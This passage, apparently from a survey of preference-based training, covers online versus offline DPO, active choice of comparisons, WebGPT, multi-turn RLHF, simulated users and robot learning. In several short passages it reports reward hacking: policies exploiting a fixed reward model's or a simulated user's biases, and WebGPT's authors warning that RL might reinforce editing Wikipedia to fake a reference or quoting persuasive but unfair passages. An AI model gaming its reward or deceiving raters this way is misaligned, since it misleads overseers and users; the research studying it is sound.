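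The experimental evidence for the bonus is thin. Xie and colleagues trained a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, with labels from a preference model instead of people. XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. After the first round, XPO had scored slightly lower on both. They warn that changing the random seed can shift such scores by 3 or 4 points, so these differences could be noise.

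### New answers, old labels

XPO needs new labels in every round, unlike much of the training that researchers call "online". In that training, the policy generates new answers, but a reward model trained once on stored comparisons scores them. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that "online" has no agreed definition in preference learning, and that some researchers class RLHF with a fixed reward model as offline.

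In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the new answers are useful on their own. Their online and offline versions used the same loss function, a relative of DPO called IPO, and differed only in where the answers came from. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a large model supplied the preference labels instead of people. It had 11 billion parameters, compared with 770 million for the policies, and relabelled four public datasets. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons. The best online results were also higher on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried many more settings for the offline version.

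This is odd, because both versions started from the same labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that turning comparisons into a reward model can only lose information about what people want, and that sampling more text from the policy can't add any. The paper proves that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum at each step.

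Yet they also found a gap between online and offline DPO when they trained Pythia models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Both versions used the same settings. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest became the training pair. After the same number of updates, the online model's summaries did better in GPT-4o's evaluation. A further online round also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

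Both groups tested possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees more varied answers | Tang and colleagues saved all the answers from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on them | little gain, except on one chat dataset |
| The stored answers are too poor | Tang and colleagues trained offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | only slightly better than the starting model |
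| The policies are too small | Tang and colleagues enlarged them to 11 billion parameters | the gap shrank slowly |
| Extra training pairs make the optimization easier | Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the data for online DPO | almost no gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Swamy and colleagues trained everything on one model's answers | an online round after offline DPO still helped |

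The poor result with the finished policy's answers is the most surprising, because those answers were much better than the ones in the original data. Tang and colleagues found that offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. This is probably because changing the probability of text the policy would hardly ever write has little effect on the text it usually writes. Online training avoids this problem because all its pairs come from the current policy. The answers don't have to be completely fresh, since shuffling the data slightly did no harm.

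The online policies wrote better answers than the offline policies but were worse at ranking answers. When used as reward models, the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked slightly less than half correctly.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, had offered a theoretical explanation based on coverage, meaning how well the stored answers represent what a policy might write. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B about equally often and a third answer, C, once in a thousand times. The stored comparisons contain only A and B, and people prefer A 90% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, a policy that gives A nine times as often as B fits these labels perfectly, however often it gives C. The DPO loss is therefore the same whether the policy leaves C at one in a thousand or gives C 90% of the time,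 A 9% and B 1%. RLHF distinguishes the two cases because it uses the policy's own samples to estimate the KL divergence from the starting model, which is about 0.4 nats in the first case and 5.9 in the second.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs stored answers that cover everything any policy might write, while RLHF needs coverage only within a limited KL divergence of the starting model. The shuffled-data experiment doesn't refute this, since even the answers from an entire online run fall far short of covering everything. But coverage is probably not the full explanation. Song and colleagues improved DPO by measuring the KL penalty on new, unlabelled answers, but Swamy and colleagues, who include three of the same five authors, later pointed out that adding such a penalty doesn't fully close the gap.

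Their own hypothesis is that judging an answer is simpler than writing one. They give the example of a maze. Seeing that people prefer paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall is enough to learn what counts as success. Learning the best policy directly from comparisons would require examples that settle which way to turn at every square. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model can get close to the truth with too few labels to determine a good policy. Reinforcement learning then computes the policy without further labels, much as it did the planning on Atari.

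Two results on the summaries fit this idea. Ordinary reward models predicted unseen comparisons better than policies used as reward models did, even though both started from the same network and were trained on the same data. Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries about as well as full-sized ones did. Swamy and colleagues present their hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it. The hypothesis predicts that online training has no such advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

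Results from other tasks are mixed:

- In *LIONs* (2024), a model that had already learned from 10,000 stored comparisons needed only 10,000 pairs of its own answers to match offline training on 100,000 stored ones.
- For psychological counselling, *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) found that pairs of the model's own answers helped a model with 3 billion parameters. With 8 billion, they only matched the best results of offline training, though performance was more stable.
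- *CroCo* (2026) reports the opposite result. Offline DPO improved steadily to about 0.6 points above the baseline and stayed there, while online DPO never moved more than 0.2 points from it. The paper blames the fixed reward model, whose biases the online policy learned to exploit.

The *CroCo* result shows that new answers without new labels do not solve over-optimization. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, too, the reward model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the stored data, and the policy's quality eventually fell.

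*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes semi-online DPO, a compromise in which the model that writes the answers is updated only every $s$ training steps. With $s = 1$, training is fully online. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) adopted semi-online training to design proteins, citing evidence that it works as well as fully online training.

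### Choosing which answers people compare

New labels, unlike new answers alone, do add information about what people want. How much they add depends on the question. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had a small Gemini model write 100 answers to each prompt and compared four ways of picking two of them for labelling:

- Passive exploration, the usual practice, takes two ordinary samples.
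- Boltzmann exploration favours answers that the reward model scores highly.
- "Infomax" uses ten reward models and picks the pair on which their predictions vary most. This is essentially the disagreement rule of 2017.
- Double Thompson sampling picks one of the ten reward models at random and takes its favourite answer, then does the same again until it has two different answers.

If all ten reward models give two of the answers low scores but rank them in different orders, infomax may select that pair for comparison, even though it doesn't matter which is worse. Double Thompson sampling selects only answers that at least one reward model ranks first.

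Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first and then fell far behind, perhaps because it used labels on questions that didn't help to identify good answers.

These experiments kept the language model fixed and tested how well the final reward model could pick the best of 100 new answers. This test probably favours the active methods, because picking the best of 100 depends on telling very good answers apart, and ordinary samples rarely include two such answers. The labels came from a reward model based on a larger Gemini model.

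Two years later, Asghari and colleagues combined choosing comparisons with training the policy. For each prompt, a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters wrote sixteen answers, and an ensemble of 100 small networks, all attached to the same large reward model, predicted the outcome for every possible pair. The system then requested a label for the pair whose predictions had the highest variance. For a prompt about whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative, it chose "positive" and "Neutral." The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label for that pair would have added almost no information.

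With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched offline RLHF with 200,000. The rule that had done worse than random choice on some Atari tasks, and worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024, now came out ahead. One reason may be that the answers came from the policy in training, so even a badly chosen question was about something the policy might write. Hu and colleagues had found the same advantage in asking about a robot's most recent behaviour. A hundred networks should also measure uncertainty better than three. Asghari and colleagues didn't test these explanations or include double Thompson sampling in the comparison.

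Their paper also projects that a million labels would be worth a billion in offline RLHF, a gain of 1,000 times. To get this figure, they fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels. For the gain to grow from about 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, the exponent $b$ for offline RLHF has to be roughly half that of the new method. Both curves also have to keep their shape, in the offline case for 5,000 times more labels than anyone had tried. The tenfold saving is a measurement, but the thousandfold saving is a guess about a very distant part of the curve.

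This experiment also used only simulated labels, which came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The same model evaluated the final policies. If it had a bias, such as favoring confident answers, a policy that learned to exploit that bias faster would have looked more efficient.

### Updating the reward model during training

Part of the saving came from keeping the reward model up to date. Asghari and colleagues compared a single round of labels with two ways of adding more. In the periodic version, they collected a new batch of 25,600 labels on the current policy's answers, then retrained both the reward model and the policy from their starting points on everything collected so far. In the online version, both models changed a little after every 64 labels, much as in the Atari work. Both versions did much better than a single round, even with randomly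 chosen pairs.

Continuous updates had a tendency to go wrong. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but made the results worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented it with a small change to the policy update, which for an answer $y$ compared with another answer $y'$ is

$$\big(\hat P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

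apart from a penalty for moving too far from an average of recent policies. Without $\varepsilon$, an answer with a 70% chance of winning gets a weight of 0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, say, the weights are 0.25 and −0.15, so the update encourages good answers more strongly than it discourages bad ones. If all the answers were ordinary samples from the policy, the constant would cancel out on average, as a baseline does. But many of the updates use the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen answers, so it can make a real difference. Why it prevents the collapse is unclear.

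They also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than the version with a reward model. A reward model can score many more answers than people label, and the online system used this to train on additional prompts without requesting labels for them.

The savings are measured in labels and exclude the computing needed to write and score sixteen answers per prompt. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) add old comparisons to each round of an algorithm much like XPO, and prove that this can reduce the number of new labels it needs. They describe fresh feedback as expensive because it requires people to be available throughout training and a large model to be constantly updated and redeployed.

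The weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta in 2022 and 2023 resembled the periodic version. The experiments with Gemma show that updating the reward model more often can work with simulated raters, but they are not evidence that any company now updates it during a commercial model's training run.

With human labelers, turnaround time would be an obstacle. At the 30-minute turnaround of OpenAI's 2019 experiments, 20,000 labels in successive batches of 64 would take six and a half days, and a million would take almost eleven months. Larger batches would be faster, and they might reduce quality only a little, since slightly outdated answers did no harm in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

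## Preference training with longer horizons and reacting environments, 2021–2026

A chat model's task still ends after one reply, even with better exploration and fresher labels. Other researchers kept preferences as the source of the reward but let the model act several times in an environment that responds, such as a web browser, a conversation or a physical workspace.

### A language model that browses

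Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web before answering a question. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step the model gets a text summary with the question, the visible part of the current page and a few other details. It then issues one command:

- search with Bing
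- click a link or go back a page
- find a phrase on the page, scroll up or down, or jump to the top
- quote a passage, which saves it as a reference
- stop browsing, either to write an answer or to skip a nonsensical or controversial question

The model has no memory of earlier steps except what the summary records, so the summary is the state of a Markov decision process. Browsing also ends when the model reaches a limit on the number of actions or the length of its references. During reinforcement learning, the limit on actions varied at random between 20 and 100. The model then writes its answer from the question and the passages it has quoted.

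A browsing model can't choose its whole response in advance, because the best link to click depends on what the search returns. Nakano and colleagues' model could only search Bing and follow existing links, so it could do very little to change the web. They warned that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it.

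GPT-3 couldn't use the browsing commands, so the researchers first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, about 16,000 of which were used to train the reward model. The reward model received the question, the answer and the references, but not the browsing that had produced them. A good search was therefore rewarded only through the final answer. PPO maximized this single score minus a KL penalty applied at each token. After every episode, the researchers had the model write 15 extra answers from the same references, which made training about twice as sample-efficient.

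Reinforcement learning helped less than choosing among several attempts. People preferred the PPO model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time, compared with 68% for answers chosen by best-of-64 sampling from the imitation model. Combining the two methods added little, so the researchers left PPO out of their main models. People preferred the best of these models' answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the top Reddit answers 69% of the time.

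The unpredictable environment may be one reason best-of-64 did better than PPO. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model scores what it found afterwards. In a single attempt, the model must choose a search before seeing where it leads. Nakano and colleagues also pointed out that best-of-64 uses far more compute per question and needs no tuning, and that PPO makes the policy less varied. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-$n$ policies, so PPO may have exploited its errors more easily. They didn't test these explanations separately.

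The references let labelers check an answer without doing their own research. But they also let the model earn reward by picking passages that labelers would find convincing, even if the passages didn't reflect the evidence fairly.

### Judging a conversation by how it ends

In a conversation, the environment is the other person. When a user reports that a program is crashing, the assistant can guess the cause or ask for the error message, and the better choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a library is missing and a 40% chance that a settings file is damaged. A rater who sees only the assistant's next reply will probably prefer instructions for reinstalling the library, because a question doesn't solve the problem by itself.

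Now suppose the conversation continues. Solving the problem earns 10 points, a short extra exchange subtracts 1, and reinstalling the library unnecessarily subtracts 5. The assistant is 60% sure about the library, so the explanation scores $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5 = 8$ on average. If the assistant asks, the user pastes the error message and the next reply fixes the problem, for a score of 9, so asking is now the better choice. If the assistant were 90% sure about the library, the explanation would average 9.5, and asking would waste the user's time.

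In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) use a similar case to argue for comparing complete conversations. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) still labels single replies but bases the labels on simulated later turns. On ambiguous questions, this led to a 5% improvement in a standard measure of how well the model recovered the answers different users wanted.

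In the method of Shani and colleagues, each reply is one action and the conversation so far is the state. A preference model reads two finished conversations and predicts which is better. It doesn't have to give either one a score, so it can represent circular preferences, which the Bradley–Terry model can't. Without scores, however, a policy can only be good compared with another policy. Leaving out the KL penalty, the value of reply $y$ in state $s$ is

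$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[P(\text{this conversation} \succ \text{a conversation by } \pi') \mid s, y\big].$$

The rival conversation starts from the beginning, not from $s$, so a reply gets little credit for rescuing a conversation that the policy should have avoided. The algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), uses the current policy as its own rival. An idealized version provably converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, once the KL penalty is included.

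MTPO was tested on simulated lessons, in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model that might prefer discussions, lectures or hands-on work. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the example lessons, labelled the preferences and judged the main comparisons, so no preferences came from humans. With models of 3 billion parameters, ordinary RLHF with a reward model for whole conversations beat RLHF on single replies 82% of the time, and a variant of MTPO beat whole-conversation RLHF 86% of the time. With 770 million parameters, the figures were 55% and 71%.

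Another baseline completed the lesson from each of two replies and labelled the replies by which lesson was better. Whole-conversation RLHF still won 59% of comparisons against it, as judged by a smaller model. This is surprising because the baseline's labels took the future into account. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date as the policy changes, just as the value of the right door in the corridor depends on how the robot chooses a box.

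They also trained a model to sell cars, with the sale price as the true reward. MTPO with a learned preference model averaged 58.6, about the same as training directly on the price (58.4), while RLHF averaged 53.2. The preference labels came from a Bradley–Terry model applied to the prices, so circular preferences can't explain RLHF's lower result.

### Conversations the model has shaped itself

A chat model trained only on the last reply of recorded conversations later has to continue conversations shaped by its own earlier replies. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, REFUEL, to remove this mismatch. A similar mismatch arose in Pong when all the labels came from random play.

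The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. It then writes two different replies, $y$ and $y'$, and completes the conversation after each. An existing reward model scores both complete conversations. REFUEL fits the new policy so that

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s)}\right] \approx R - R',$$

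where $R$ and $R'$ are the two scores and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. Suppose $\eta = 0.5$ and the crash conversation scores 9 after the question and 8 after the explanation. The odds of asking rather than explaining then grow by a factor of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. The users' random reactions make each difference noisy, but it is correct on average. REFUEL therefore needs no value network, and it doesn't need the deterministic transitions that DPO relies on.

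Comparing two replies by what happens after them requires two continuations of the conversation from the same point. A simulated user can provide both, but a real person who has already responded to one reply can't respond to the other as if they had never seen the first.

The experiments started from Llama-3-8B, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 simulated the user. GPT-4 compared the trained models' conversations with the original model's on 500 test prompts. Four of the methods used the same kind of regression but differed in who wrote the earlier turns and which replies they trained on. The last three columns give win rates in percent.

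| Earlier turns | Replies trained | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from recorded data | last | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| from recorded data | any turn | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| by the current policy | last | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| by the current policy (REFUEL) | any turn | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Each change alone raised the average by almost 3 points, and both together raised it by 5. With 500 prompts, each individual figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the small lead at turn 5 could be noise. REFUEL also beat the 70-billion-parameter model at turns 4 and 5, but that model did better in the first three turns and on average.

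In a second experiment, the user's questions came from human conversations and stayed the same whatever the model replied. REFUEL again had the highest win rate, 79.6% against 73.4% for the best alternative on one dataset and 82.8% against 80.2% on another. Clarifying questions can't explain this gain, because the user would ignore them and ask the next question. It may come from the model learning to continue well from its own earlier answers.

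### Whether simulated users are good enough

The value of asking about the error message depends on how the user responds. Suppose half of users reply that they can't find one. The assistant then has to guess anyway, one exchange later, for an average of 7 points. Asking is now worth $(9 + 7)/2 = 8$, no more than explaining at once. An assistant trained with a simulated user who always pastes the message would ask too often.

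Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same algorithm and the same language models as judges, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was trained on messages that real people had sent to OpenAI's models. The researchers then had 283 people talk to the resulting assistants.

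The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons with the untrained original, no better than chance, while the one trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58%. Yet the role-play assistant had earned higher rewards with its own simulator during training. It had learned to exploit the simulated user's behaviour, much as a policy can exploit a frozen reward model. The same judges compared both assistants, so the main problem was the simulated environment.

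On a benchmark of real users' requests, making the role-play more realistic with real opening messages and varied personalities raised the win rate over the original assistant from 55% to 61%. A larger role-playing model brought no clear further gain. With the simulator trained on real messages, the win rate was 68%, and 75% with a larger model.

Studies of simulators used to test agents have found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants and found that the simulated users were too cooperative, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The simulated customers were least accurate as substitutes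 for speakers of African American and Indian English.

Simulation can still produce an assistant that people like better. *CollabLLM* (2025) estimates a reply's long-term effect by simulating the turns that might follow. In a test where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, this training increased their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The result covers one kind of task, but it is better evidence than a win rate against the simulator used in training.

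### Robots after 2018

Robot researchers never lost the reacting environment, but they had to reduce the amount of practice and labelling. PEBBLE, by Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), begins with a practice period without labels, in which a simulated robot's reward for a state is

$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state that the robot has already visited. Unfamiliar states lie far from earlier ones and earn more, so the robot learns a variety of movements for people to compare.

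PEBBLE then alternates between collecting comparisons and training the policy. Its learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), reuses stored experience, whereas the 2017 algorithms discarded each batch after using it. Stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes, a problem Ibarz and colleagues also had to address on Atari, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after each change.

In three simulated running and walking tasks, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward, using 1,400 labels from a program. A version of the 2017 system that used PPO got more labels but fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. Adding the exploration stage to that version improved its results on two of the tasks. Recalculating the rewards clearly helped PEBBLE on the one task where Lee and colleagues tested that step separately.

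The researchers also gave feedback themselves, teaching the Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had used 900, but the two groups did not measure the quality of their flips on a common scale. A two-legged robot walked on one leg when trained with the benchmark's own reward, but learned to use both with 200 human comparisons.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to fold shorts, set a table, put a cube in a bowl and serve toast with a spatula. Their method starts from demonstrations of varying quality. In each round, the robot tries the task, people compare its attempts, and the researchers retrain the reward model and then the policy.

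People compare robots' complete attempts at a task on several criteria, which they can name in their own words. If one robot picks up the toast with its fingers and another uses the spatula but drops it, an annotator would find it hard to choose the better attempt overall but could easily say which was more hygienic. For the toast task, 295 pairs of attempts produced nearly 1,500 judgments under 41 different labels. The criteria changed as the robot improved. In the shorts-folding task, an annotator first checked whether each fold happened at all, and later looked at wrinkles and alignment.

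The reward model takes a criterion as input and scores each moment based on everything the robot has done so far. The policy then learns to imitate the actions in every attempt, given that attempt's scores, and at test time the researchers give it high scores as input. They avoided PPO because it would need too much practice on a real robot. One drawback of this kind of imitation is that an action in a lucky attempt gets the same scores as one in a skilful attempt.

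On the four real tasks, the method outperformed the next best by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 trials per method. In a simulated task of sorting objects into containers, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary overall preferences, but this difference was within the margin of error. Methods that learned only from success or failure reached at most 17%, because the demonstrations included few complete successes.

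This system keeps the central features of the 2017 method. It learns its reward from human comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, its actions affect later states in ways it has to learn, and people keep judging the current policy's behaviour. But the feedback arrives in rounds, people watch whole attempts instead of short clips, and the robot no longer starts from random movements. Exploration depends mostly on the demonstrations and the policy's own variation, though the policy can combine behaviours from the demonstrations. In one simulation, the only fast demonstrations placed a nut on the left peg, but the robot learned to place it quickly on the right peg.

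Other robot researchers add preferences to information they already have. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats a person's interventions on a real robot arm as preferences and combines them with a reward for success. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses prior knowledge about a task to speed up learning from comparisons.

Language agents trained on automatic checks also act in an environment again, but they belong to a different line of work because their reward comes from the checks, not from a reward model trained on human comparisons. An agent might, for example, edit files and run commands until a program passes its tests. As on Atari, its actions depend on one another and it has to find out what they do. The agent gets no credit for qualities the checks don't measure. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that rule-based rewards missed much of what real users said about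 an agent's work. In the table-setting task of Torne and colleagues, robots that learned only from success or failure put the plates in the right places but often dropped them.
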